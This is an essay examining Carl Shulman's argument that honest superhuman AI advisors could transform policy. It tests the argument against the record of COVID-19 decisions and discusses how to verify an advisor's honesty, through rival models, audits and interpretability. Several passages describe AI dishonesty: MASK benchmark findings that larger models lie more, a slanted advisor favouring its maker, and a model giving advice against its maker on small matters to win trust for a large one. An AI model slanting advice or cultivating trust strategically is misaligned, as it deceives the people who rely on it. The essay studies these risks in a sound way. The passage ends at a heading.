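# Carl Shulman's argument that trustworthy AI advisors could transform government decisions

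## What Shulman argued

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of artificial intelligence, argues that superhuman AI advisors could greatly improve how countries govern themselves and what their citizens know, as long as people can tell that the advice is honest. An AI advisor is a system that tells a person what is likely to be true or to happen and leaves the decision to that person. A finance minister might ask one how much a tax will raise, or a president might ask whether a rival government is bluffing. Shulman thinks that many policy failures involved a biased or mistaken belief at some point, and that sound estimates at every step would have made them much less severe.

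Shulman made the case at length in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, an interview that Rob Wiblin and Keiran Harris published on 5 July 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Shulman studied philosophy at Toronto and Harvard and then law at New York University. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) introduced him as an independent researcher. According to the February 2021 version of *Carl Shulman*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 80,000 Hours, where he directed careers research.

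The idea had already been circulating among a small group of people who discuss "AI for epistemics", AI tools that help people work out what is true. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of such projects written by Lukas Finnveden and released on 3 January, opens by thanking Shulman for many of the ideas. Finnveden gave three reasons for hope. Developers might make AI systems that pursue the truth more reliably than people usually do. AI would make thorough investigations cheap. And because researchers control what information an AI system has been given, they can test whether it correctly answers questions whose answers were withheld from it. In May, Todd (2024) pitched the same idea to entrepreneurs in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* and named Shulman as the first person to suggest it. Finnveden's August follow-up, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for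 Epistemics"?* (2024), cites the podcast and again credits Shulman with many of its ideas. Because these pieces draw on Shulman's own ideas, their agreement with him adds little independent support.

### Four premises

Shulman was talking, not writing a paper, and he never numbered his steps. Put in order, they make four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governing consists largely of cognitive tasks, and those are the tasks where AI adds most.
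2. Many disputed policy questions have factual answers, and AI trained for accuracy can give unbiased estimates of them, that is, probabilities or quantities that do not lean towards the answer someone would like.
3. The people who rely on those estimates can check that they are honest.
4. Leaders, and enough voters, have reasons to act on them.

Conclusion: policy and public knowledge improve greatly.

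Shulman spent little time on the claim about cognitive tasks. Politicians, officials, journalists, scientists and voters all read, weigh evidence, predict and argue, and AI does work of that kind. He had little doubt that AI will eventually do it well, because he thinks any really advanced society will have excellent forecasting for the same reason it will have the germ theory of disease.

The claim that disputed questions have factual answers is more contentious. Shulman had in mind questions in social science, history and foreign affairs, forecasts of world events, and the effects of legal manoeuvres. People now mostly rely on judgement for these, and those with different leanings give different answers even where a correct one exists. The physical sciences are already good at producing definite knowledge, and AI will help them produce more. But he thought the change could be more drastic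 in politics, even if AI's answers there stay fairly inaccurate in absolute terms, because the current answers are so distorted. The argument also applies to disputes about values, since these tend to include factual claims. His example was the old argument that women should be kept out of a profession because they would not want to enter it, which, if true, would make the ban unnecessary.

Shulman called the ability of different parties to trust that an AI system is honest "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". If someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends a rule that suits OpenAI, they have good reason to doubt the answer even if it is correct. Shulman's remedies include examining the inside of a model and having rival parties train their own. He expected large improvements in policy only "given all of that".

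### What an unbiased estimate is worth

Shulman argued that unbiased estimates matter a great deal, even though they are only estimates, because people drift to extremes on questions that data never fully settle. If the most reasonable view is that X is 70% likely, people who find X convenient act as though it were 100% likely, and others act as though it were 0%.

An example with invented numbers shows how treating an uncertain claim as settled leads to bad decisions. Suppose a measure costs 60 and returns 100 if X is true and nothing if X is false. At a 70% chance of X, it returns 70 on average (0.7 × 100), for an expected gain of 10. A faction that treats X as false expects no return and rejects the measure. If the payoff were 80 instead, the average return would be 56, less than the cost. A faction that treats X as certain would expect a return of 80 and adopt the measure anyway, at an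 expected loss of 4.

It makes sense to act when the probability of X exceeds the cost divided by the payoff. That threshold is 60% when the payoff is 100 and 75% when the payoff is 80. An estimate of 70% falls between the two, as would 65% or 73%, so the advisor can be useful without being exact. One faction would reject the measure however little it cost, and the other would accept it at any cost below the full payoff. A real policy question involves many judgements of this kind. Shulman described a hundred little decisions, each slanted, adding up to an answer that is radically off, with an explanation of the error too long for a casual voter or a busy politician to read.

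Advice can't settle every part of this calculation. Whether the payoff is worth 100 or 80 may depend on how much someone values a year of schooling against a risk to old people, which no one can determine by estimating X.

### From advice to better decisions

Self-interest gives leaders the most direct reason to act on an AI advisor's estimates. Leaders want results, or at least re-election, and an advisor could forecast both what a policy will do and what voters will think of it two, four or six years later. A leader can rely on an advisor that allies or subordinates built or audited, without having to persuade the whole country that it is reliable. In Shulman's main example, the COVID-19 pandemic, a president learns that faster vaccine trials would improve his chances at the next election. This works as far as the leader's interest and the public's coincide, as Shulman argues they do in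 this example.

A leader who knows what to do still has to get thousands of people to do it. Even a president who badly wants a result cannot understand every technology involved or find enough trusted experts to put one in every agency. AI advisors could fill those roles. They could read all the reports sent up by the agencies, including contradictory ones, and identify the particular rule, committee or appointment causing delays. Shulman thinks a shortage of people capable of carrying out a given aim would no longer be a problem.

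Lower-ranking officials worry instead about blame. An official who reports bad news early may be punished for it, and one who spends public money on something that then fails will certainly be criticized, while preventing a disaster earns little credit. Shulman imagined a publicly available system, "HonestGPT", whose estimates everyone knows. Officials could defend their decisions by showing that they followed it, and politicians could cite it to justify unpopular ones. A politician who went against it and turned out to be wrong would look much worse than if no such estimate had existed. This works only if the advice is public, because private advice doesn't protect anyone from voters. The protection also depends on the advisor's reputation, so an official who follows a mistaken advisor is just as well protected if everyone believes it.

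Shulman also argued that AI could make public claims much easier to check. Journalists seldom invent sources, he observed, because invention is too easy to expose. Misleading readers with a selection of true statements is much safer, because exposing it takes a long argument that few will follow. He suggested that an AI system could estimate what an article leads its readers to believe and compare that with answers on record, such as the government's figures for wheat production in Iowa. A watchdog with a modest budget could then check a billion claims. A newspaper that reports one party asserting X and another denying it could add the answer of a truth-tracking AI system, one whose answers would change if the facts were different. Misquoting that answer would be as easy to catch as an arithmetic error. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes similar but nearer-term tools, including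 notes that add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet and software that marks sentences which persuade but mislead.

Voters could also ask AI advisors which party would leave them better off in four years, by their own standards, and how much of what happened in the last four years was due to the government rather than to events like a hurricane. Shulman thought the political effect could be enormous even if only 5% of voters took the answers seriously and switched sides accordingly.

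In all of these cases a person still makes the decision, but it is less clear how much that means in practice. Shulman told Wiblin and Harris that a law reserving certain decisions for humans might only produce a human who rubber-stamps whatever the AI advisors recommend, much as chief executives and politicians already sign what their staff write. In Forethought's list, Finnveden raised a further problem. People have so far needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, but they would no longer need them if AI made all the decisions. A minister who cannot question the advice, look at the alternatives or refuse has handed over the decision, even if the law still assigns it to the minister.

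### Accurate, honest, trusted, trustworthy

Four words in this argument are easy to confuse. An advisor is accurate if its beliefs are true, and honest if it reports its best estimate regardless of whom it favors. It is trusted if people believe it, and trustworthy if they would be right to believe it, which requires both accuracy and honesty.

Researchers have distinguished accuracy from honesty in much the same way. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls a system dishonest when it states what it assesses as false, and incompetent when it states a falsehood that it assesses as true. It adds that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot find out what a model assesses as true.

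Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoided this problem by comparing a model's answers with each other. They asked each of 30 language models neutral questions and took its consistent answer as its belief. They also asked about the same matter in a task that rewarded a falsehood, such as writing a press statement, and counted a lie whenever the two answers conflicted. Among 27 of the models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the lying rates are out of date, but the pattern is still evidence against assuming that advisors will become honest simply by becoming more capable.

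An advisor to a government would have to meet a stricter standard than that test. Ren and colleagues counted only outright falsehoods, not omissions, and a system can satisfy the definition in *Truthful AI* by keeping quiet. An advisor that gives a minister only the convenient evidence would pass both, but it would be doing what Shulman objects to in bad journalism.

People may put great trust in an AI advisor that flatters them and none in an excellent one. If they trust an advisor, leaders can act on its advice with confidence, officials can use it to defend their decisions, and newspapers can cite it, even when the advice is false. Finnveden therefore wanted people to trust AI systems only as much as the systems deserve.

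### Two worries and a best guess

Shulman named two things that could go wrong even if the technology works. One is that people suppress it because it produces knowledge that they, or someone with power over them, find uncomfortable. He imagined Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI systems weaken their users' faith while others strengthen it, and choosing more of the latter for themselves as well as for everyone else. Suppression wouldn't require a decree, either. A believer might well ask an AI assistant for help in staying a good believer, even though hardly anyone would buy a service that advertised lies.

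The other worry is that some of the decisions for which good advice would matter most, those about AI itself, may come before the advisors are good enough or before anyone can check them. Forethought's list leaves open whether AI will become able to analyse such problems before it becomes able to cause them. Finnveden wrote in the August essay that his probability of AI systems seizing control would more than halve if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. Todd proposed offering political leaders a free version, so that they would already be using the tool for other questions when a huge decision about AI regulation suddenly arrived.

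Shulman expected AI to make public knowledge either much better or much worse. His "actual best guess" was that it would become hugely better, with people largely converging on empirical truth where it exists. He gave no probability for this, and he immediately raised concerns about North Korea and China, where managing what people believe is already official doctrine.

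## The COVID-19 example, checked against the record

Shulman's main illustration is the COVID-19 pandemic, from the years before it to the disputes over vaccines near its end. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he calls it his account of "how AI advisors would have really saved us from COVID-19". Auditors, economists and a British public inquiry have examined many of the same decisions. They largely agree with him about how much harm the delays did, but their findings on why the delays happened are more mixed. The causes matter because an advisor can only help where bad information was part of the problem.

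### Prevention before 2020

Shulman thought the danger was common knowledge because the 1918 influenza had killed tens of millions of people and two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had recently caused smaller outbreaks. He said governments could have justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention, or even $100 billion. The money would have bought global surveillance and flexible sensors that could detect a new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, China.

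Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that costs the world $10 trillion. Shulman gave $10 trillion as a minimum for the cost of COVID-19, and the 1% is only for illustration. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion a year. To break even, a prevention programme that costs $50 billion a year would have to remove half the risk, and one that costs $100 billion a year would have to remove all of it.

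The case is easier to make when the losses are larger. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate of $12 trillion in lost output over 2020 and 2021. It doubles the monthly figure to $1 trillion to allow for damage to health and education, which comes to $24 trillion over two years. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that pandemics cost the world over $300 billion in an average year.

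| Assumption | Expected loss per year | Share of risk that $50bn a year must remove | Share that $100bn a year must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing $10tn | $100bn | 50% | 100% |
| 1% chance of losing $24tn | $240bn | 21% | 42% |
| Estimate cited by Athey and colleagues | $300bn | 17% | 33% |

So Shulman's $100 billion is defensible if it removes about a third of the risk. He thought that spending hundreds of billions on the most promising measures would probably have prevented COVID-19, but he offered no evidence of how much risk sensors and surveillance remove. The programme that Athey and colleagues describe is much cheaper, though it would shorten pandemics rather than prevent them. It would cost $60 billion up front for vaccine plants and supplies, then $2.2 billion a year, for an expected net gain of $28 billion a year.

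Even with a good forecast, a government that pays for prevention gets only part of the benefit, because a pandemic's losses are global.

### Wuhan and containment

Shulman supposed that local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news because a panic could hurt their careers. Something like this did happen in early January 2020, when the city's police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness. In Shulman's scenario, AI advisors would read the mixed reports for the central government and forecast what an uncontrolled outbreak would do to the economy and the ruling party's standing. Other AI advisors would tell local officials what would best serve the country and give them cover for reporting bad news.

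This protects them only if their superiors want the news. A government that punishes doctors for unwelcome reports could also have its AI system leave such reports out.

Shulman thought that with earlier notice, countries could have stopped flights, traced contacts, and perhaps contained the virus as they had contained SARS. An advisor would have told each government whether its tracing was good enough and what to change. This advice would have had to work within January, and contact tracing would have required tests by then. On 2 February *The New York Times* reported that many leading experts expected a pandemic, and a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the paper that containment was "increasingly unlikely". *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, by the forum writer Yarrow, collects these and other dated warnings.

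### The American test

Shulman complained that the CDC botched its own test while preventing anyone else from testing. The AI advisor he proposes would have shown the president how an undetected epidemic threatened his re-election, and told him to override the agency's objections.

Government auditors found more neglect and less obstruction than Shulman described. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the CDC assigned the test kit to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000. On 15 January 2020 the lead scientist asked for about 20 more people. About 13 came, some part-time. A second CDC laboratory was short of space and, against its usual practice, made viral material and test ingredients at the same time. CDC scientists later concluded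 that contamination had caused false positives. Staff used about four different versions of the quality-control procedures. The CDC shipped the kits before it had finished checking them, and some public health laboratories could not get them to work. The CDC needed about three more weeks to deliver a good kit, on 28 February.

The CDC published information that others could use to build their own tests, so it did not simply forbid alternatives to its kit. But federal rules required laboratories to verify a test before using it on patients. Until they could verify the CDC's kit, the CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country that could test people.

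A president who ordered the agency to hurry would have added to the pressure its staff already felt every day. Shulman's more general point about expertise holds up better. Most of the managers above the lead scientist were not scientists. They trusted the laboratory and asked it about timelines. An advisor that could read the laboratory's records might have told them that the laboratory was understaffed and its procedures contradicted each other.

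### Paying for vaccines

Operation Warp Speed was the US programme to speed up vaccine development and pay for mass production before trials finished. Shulman thought that it was large by historical standards but far too small, and that "an order of magnitude or more" in extra funds would have been worth it. He suggested that officials held back partly because they feared blame if a vaccine they had paid for failed, and that a public estimate from HonestGPT would have eased that fear.

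Economists agree with Shulman that the government should have spent more on vaccines. In April 2020, before Warp Speed began, economists who later co-wrote the 2022 review advised the United States to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidate vaccines. The programme spent $18 billion on six. A later model by the same team put the best level of spending at over three times the actual amount, spread over 27 candidates. These estimates come from people who had recommended the policy, but their reasoning is easy to follow. If a pandemic costs $1 trillion a month, ending it three months sooner is worth $3 trillion, so it makes sense to build factories even for vaccines that will probably fail.

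A tenfold increase is harder to defend. In the team's figures, a portfolio of five vaccines had a 70.8% chance of containing at least one success, 15 had an 85.8% chance, and 20 had 87.3%, so the last five candidates added only 1.5 percentage points. Money was not the only constraint. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found shortages of factories, skilled staff and materials. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to take a week. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had to deliver by the end of March. Earlier spending might have eased some of these shortages, and Castillo and colleagues wanted governments to find out by inviting bids for extra capacity.

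Shulman said European countries haggled over prices and lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they "saved". Castillo and colleagues' figures fit this surprisingly well. In early 2021 they valued extra capacity at $576 to $989 for each yearly course of vaccine, about 14 to 165 times the $6 to $40 that buyers were paying per course. But that benefit goes to the whole world, and the comparison assumes that a higher price brings more vaccine, which is often not the case. A company paid a fixed price per dose earns the same whether it delivers in a month or a year, so Athey and colleagues recommend paying for production capacity instead.

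The EU's auditors put less weight on price. The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) dates the start of EU purchasing to 18 June 2020, two months after Britain set up its vaccine taskforce and a month after the US announced Warp Speed. Price, liability and delivery dates were all priorities in the talks. The European Commission did not fully analyse how manufacturers would make and supply the vaccines until after it had signed most of the contracts, and most of those contracts had no specific provisions for supply disruptions. By the end of June 2021, AstraZeneca and Janssen had each delivered only a third of the agreed doses.

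Britain paid about £10 a dose on average and the EU about €15. The averages cover different vaccines and periods, but they make it hard to blame the EU's delay only on unwillingness to pay. Some of Britain's advantage also meant fewer doses for the EU. A Brussels court found that AstraZeneca had broken its EU contract by reserving the output of certain factories for the United Kingdom. An advisor that helps one country write a better contract may only get that country its doses ahead of others, without increasing the total supply.

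### Challenge trials, schools and vaccine refusal

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, so they learn whether a vaccine works without waiting for people to catch the disease. Shulman's AI advisor would have urged President Trump to use these trials because they could have brought vaccines months earlier. It would also have pointed out causes of delay, including arguments over preparing the virus and committees that stopped work for the weekend.

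Britain ran the first challenge study with this virus, and its researchers did not infect a volunteer until March 2021, three months after the country began vaccinating. The delay was real, but the gain from removing it is less certain. Testing a vaccine on young, healthy volunteers cannot show how well it protects old people, and the shortage of doses in January 2021 suggests that few would have been ready if the results had come earlier. Even a few doses would still have helped. Athey and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccinating the first 20% of a population brings 80% of the reduction in deaths.

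Shulman said little about schools, only that advice would have brought similar benefits by taking account of what pupils lost. He said more about the hostility to vaccines that grew among American conservatives after Joe Biden took office, arguing that an advisor built by conservatives, such as Elon Musk's Grok, would have told them that refusing vaccines was killing their own voters. But the most useful fact was already public by December 2020, when trials had found the first two American vaccines about 95% effective. People who rejected that result had an estimate but no source they believed, so Shulman's remedy works only if they can come to believe an AI advisor.

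### Who knew, and who decided

What an advisor can do depends on who had the relevant knowledge. Sometimes nobody had it, sometimes someone other than the decision-maker had it, and sometimes the decision-maker had it but had reasons not to act.

| Failure | Who knew | What better advice could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating the virus's spread in Britain, early March 2020 | Nobody, for lack of tests | Given a better estimate and pressed for testing |
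| Understaffed CDC laboratory | The lead scientist, but senior leaders provided little oversight | A great deal |
| Weak EU supply contracts | Manufacturers knew their production problems better than the Commission | A great deal, before the Commission signed |
| Early warnings in Wuhan | Doctors, and probably local officials | Something, if Beijing wanted to hear |
| Too little spending on vaccine plants | Economists said so publicly; some officials feared blame for failures | Something, by making caution harder to defend |
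| Weak restrictions in England, autumn 2020 | Ministers, who had warnings | Little, unless ignoring it cost them more |

The CDC kits may belong partly in another row. According to a National Public Radio report summarised by G2 Intelligence, a publisher of laboratory-industry news, a CDC scientist discovered the high failure rate on 6 February, before the kits went out, and the agency sent them anyway. But the HHS Office of Inspector General, citing the CDC's internal review, says staff noticed a discrepancy only after shipping. If the radio report is right, someone at the CDC released the kits knowing that they might fail, and another warning might not have prevented their release.

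Britain offers the closest thing to a real test of whether leaders act on advice from a respected source. Its ministers constantly cited the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), and the BBC called "following the science" a mantra of the time. In a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the UK's public inquiry found that the phrase misled people by giving the impression that decisions rested on SAGE's advice alone. That impression may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some scientists received. Politicians can therefore shift blame onto an advisor by citing it, even though they don't have to follow its advice.

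Shulman's HonestGPT would be harder to misuse in this way, because anyone could look up what it had said. SAGE began publishing its minutes only in late May 2020, and ministers still went against advice after that. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* records that the government lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 against advice that this was high-risk, and that it imposed only weak ones in the autumn despite warnings. A short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the national lockdown in November. By then SAGE usually published its minutes within a month, which was slow for an epidemic but soon enough for voters to see when ministers had ignored its advice.

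### Hindsight

After a disaster, it is easy to pick out the advice that would have helped. Yarrow's essay shows how unreliable memory of such advice is. Members of LessWrong, an internet forum devoted to clear reasoning, had congratulated themselves on spotting the pandemic early. Yarrow checked the dates and found that their most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the CDC publicly warned Americans to prepare.

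Official experts were not reliably right either. In *Science and policy in extremis*, the philosopher Birch (2021) reconstructed SAGE's advice from its minutes and papers. In February, SAGE considered mass testing unfeasible. In early March, it favoured slowing the virus without fully suppressing it, because it expected full suppression would only postpone a disastrous wave until the autumn. This made sense only if no vaccine would arrive in time and people would not change their habits for long. SAGE changed course around 16 March. An AI advisor that passed on the best expert opinion of 10 March would have recommended the wrong policy, so Shulman's argument requires one that forecasts better than the experts did.

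The best reply to the charge of hindsight is that some good advice was given at the time. The economists' $70 billion proposal came before Warp Speed and did not depend on knowing which vaccine would succeed. In August 2020 the team's model gave the leading mRNA candidates a 21.6% chance of success, below the 28.8% it gave some vaccines of older types, because no mRNA vaccine had yet gone into production. But the first two vaccines American regulators authorised were both mRNA. The team's advice was still good despite the wrong ranking, because it had recommended buying many candidates. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), one of the economists complained that governments had spent trillions on fiscal support and only about $20 billion on vaccines.

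That reply covers vaccine spending much better than it covers Wuhan or containment, where Shulman names no forecast from the time that others ignored. A fair test would also count false alarms. An advisor that called for grounding flights at every cluster of pneumonia would have been right in January 2020, but its earlier false alarms would already have made people stop listening.

### Value conflict

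Lockdowns and school closures set some people's lives against other people's freedom, income and education, and no forecast can settle how to weigh them. In a February 2020 paper, SAGE called the choice between starting with strict measures and starting with mild ones "a political decision". Birch calls this a mixed judgement, because it depends both on values and on facts about how the virus spreads. In normal times he prefers advice that only describes what each option would do, so that voters can hold politicians responsible for the choice, but he thinks a grave emergency can justify recommending a course of action.

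Shulman's AI advisor would mostly describe options, but it would still need to know what the government wanted. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that SAGE's advice suffered because ministers had not clearly stated their objectives, and a more intelligent advisor would not have supplied those objectives.

However, many of the arguments that looked like conflicts of values were partly about facts. In the summer of 2020 the British government subsidised restaurant meals. The chief medical officer nicknamed the scheme "eat out to help out the virus", and the chief scientific adviser thought it had very likely contributed to deaths. Rishi Sunak, then finance minister, said that it had prevented devastating job losses and had not caused the second wave. An AI advisor could have narrowed the uncertainty about how many infections the scheme caused and how many jobs it saved. On the economic side, the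 inquiry found little evidence that substantive modelling reached decision-makers in any of the four nations.

Timing could also matter more than values. Birch cites estimates that 20,000 to 28,000 people in England had caught the virus by 2 March 2020, and 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March. At that pace, the total more than quadrupled in a week. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It adds that if milder restrictions had come sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. People who cared most about saving lives and people who cared most about liberty could both have preferred earlier restrictions, if they had believed the forecast. School closures seldom offered an option that people with different values could all prefer. An advisor could have estimated how much pupils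 would lose and how many infections a closure would prevent, but parents, teachers and grandparents would still have had to argue about how to weigh one against the other.

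## What would make the advice trustworthy

Shulman calls the ability of people with different interests to tell that an AI system is honest a "potentially absolutely critical linchpin". His example of a chatbot that recommends rules favouring its maker shows why reading the answer isn't enough to judge honesty. Suppose a minister thinks ChatGPT is equally likely to be honest or slanted towards OpenAI. An honest system would recommend light regulation in, say, 30% of such cases, and a slanted system always would. If ChatGPT recommends light regulation, the chance that it is honest drops from 50% to 23% (0.15 ÷ 0.65), even if light regulation is right. Advice to regulate strictly would be much more convincing, because it goes against OpenAI's interest. But a cleverer slanted system might give advice against its maker's interest on small matters to earn trust for a large one.

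In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said the problem looks fairly easy once AI is a mature technology, because each party could train its own advisor from textbook methods. The problem is harder before then, when one company or country is ahead. A rival negotiating with the leader would want to examine its model, but the leader may refuse to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they are the source of its bargaining power. Most voters couldn't use the weights even if they had them. Shulman suggested several partial remedies for this period.

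### Checkers whom each side trusts

One remedy is to let people from each faction help build or audit the advisor. Shulman pointed out that American election commissions include both parties because a referee from one party would convince nobody in the other. He also hoped that Republicans, who trust Musk more than they trust other technology executives, might accept unwelcome facts from Musk's Grok that they would dismiss from ChatGPT.

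The nearest test of that hope comes from X, Musk's social network, where people can tag Grok or a rival bot, Perplexity, under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025, 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Grok did reach the audience Shulman had in mind, since the people who asked it for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. The reverse was true of Perplexity. Even so, both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

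The bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. They strongly disagreed on 13.6%, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false, and differed more mildly on the remaining third. Leaving out the milder differences, they agreed about 79% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) later found a similar level of agreement when a Perplexity model checked a sample of posts from early 2026. Where the model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" ratings and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

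On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers used through its developer interface did about as well as the humans. Wack and Warren cite revised figures from the same project, based on 1,555,275 requests and 188 rated posts, of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. So Grok may be roughly as good as a professional on these posts. But the fact-checkers disagree with each other on about two posts in five, so they can't confirm that an advisor is better than they are.

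Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when participants knew which bot they were reading, their reactions to Grok, but not to Perplexity, split by party. This complicates Shulman's plan, because the association with Musk that might lead one party to trust Grok seems to make it less useful for settling disputes between the two.

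Other experiments suggest that partisan suspicion reduces an AI advisor's influence without eliminating it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 people chatbots that the researchers had set up to lean left or right. The chatbots changed people's trust in news headlines even when the chatbot and the person had opposing political leanings, but also when the chatbot was wrong. People's willingness to believe an advisor is therefore poor evidence that it is trustworthy.

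### Agreement between rivals

Shulman's more ambitious idea is that rivals should each train a model to predict the world accurately and then compare answers. Religions have incompatible creation stories, but scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. Someone who can't follow the geology can still learn something from that agreement. Similarly, if models built by conservatives, progressives, Americans and Chinese all gave the same answer, a voter would have a reason to accept it without understanding any of the models.

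Rival models already agree on many questions that science or the public record has settled. *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small study in which the researcher Manny Rayner gave ten polarizing statements to Grok 4 and four competitors. All five models reached the same verdict on nine of them. Grok rejected the claim that climate change is a hoax and supported the claim that Donald Trump is a "chronic liar". These answers hardly suit Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, so they are good evidence that the company had not slanted them.

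They are weaker evidence that Grok had worked anything out for itself. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans who rated the major models of 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing on contentious political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a later *Washington Post* test in which Grok again leaned left, as did Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. The Decoder thinks a likely reason for Grok's lean is that it learned from the same data as the other chatbots, or even from their outputs. Models with different owners may therefore have been trained on much the same material.

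By October 2026, the research studio Convovo had asked Grok 4.7 and its main rival, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. They agreed on less than 10% of the races. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

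The study shows how much an advisor's answers can depend on things outside the model. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in Grok's search results for 39% of its answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok declined to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also found hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. An auditor who approved the model alone would have missed both the search results and the hidden instructions. The study is not a clean test of honesty about facts, because the choice of candidate depends on what the voter wants, which the researchers' question didn't specify.

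Agreement between rival models is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³). A unanimous answer is then right 98.5% of the time (51.2/52). If they always err together, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time, so consulting the second and third models adds no information.

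Most real cases fall in between. The table assumes that the three models are always right or wrong together on some share of questions and err independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | How often all three agree | How often a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 86.3% |
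| 0.77 | 89% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

In this example, the more often the models agree, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. Three rival advisors could agree nine times out of ten because they share the same errors, though someone who saw this might find it reassuring.

The 0.77 is the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, as reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Because the 0.77 was measured on forecasts, it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no answers. A high correlation also doesn't prove that the models share a bias, since two ideal forecasters with the same information would give identical probabilities and be wrong by the same amount when something surprising happened. But it does mean that asking the other two models adds little.

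*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions, where this complication doesn't arise. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. This tendency was stronger among models from the same company and, more worryingly, among more accurate models. As advisors improve, they may therefore make fewer errors, but a rival's model may be less likely to catch those that remain. An auditor could at least measure the problem before relying on agreement between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures it by asking every model each question five times and counting how often two models give the same wrong answer.

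### Looking inside the model

Shulman wanted computer scientists on each rival side to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to find what their models represent as true, as well as comparing what the models say. A model that predicts events well must represent what is going on, because its predictions depend on that. If researchers could find that representation, they could read the answer from it directly, even if the model had learned to say something else in public.

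But a model trained on human writing must also represent what people believe, since that determines what they write. On most questions with known answers, the truth and the accepted view are the same, so a researcher who uses those questions to find the model's representation of truth may find its representation of accepted opinion instead. To separate the two, the researcher needs questions on which the accepted view was wrong and the truth came out later, such as how far the coronavirus had spread in Britain in early March 2020. Today's policy disputes offer few questions like that. And if a company keeps its model closed, outsiders need the company's help to look inside it.

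### Rules that a liar cannot satisfy

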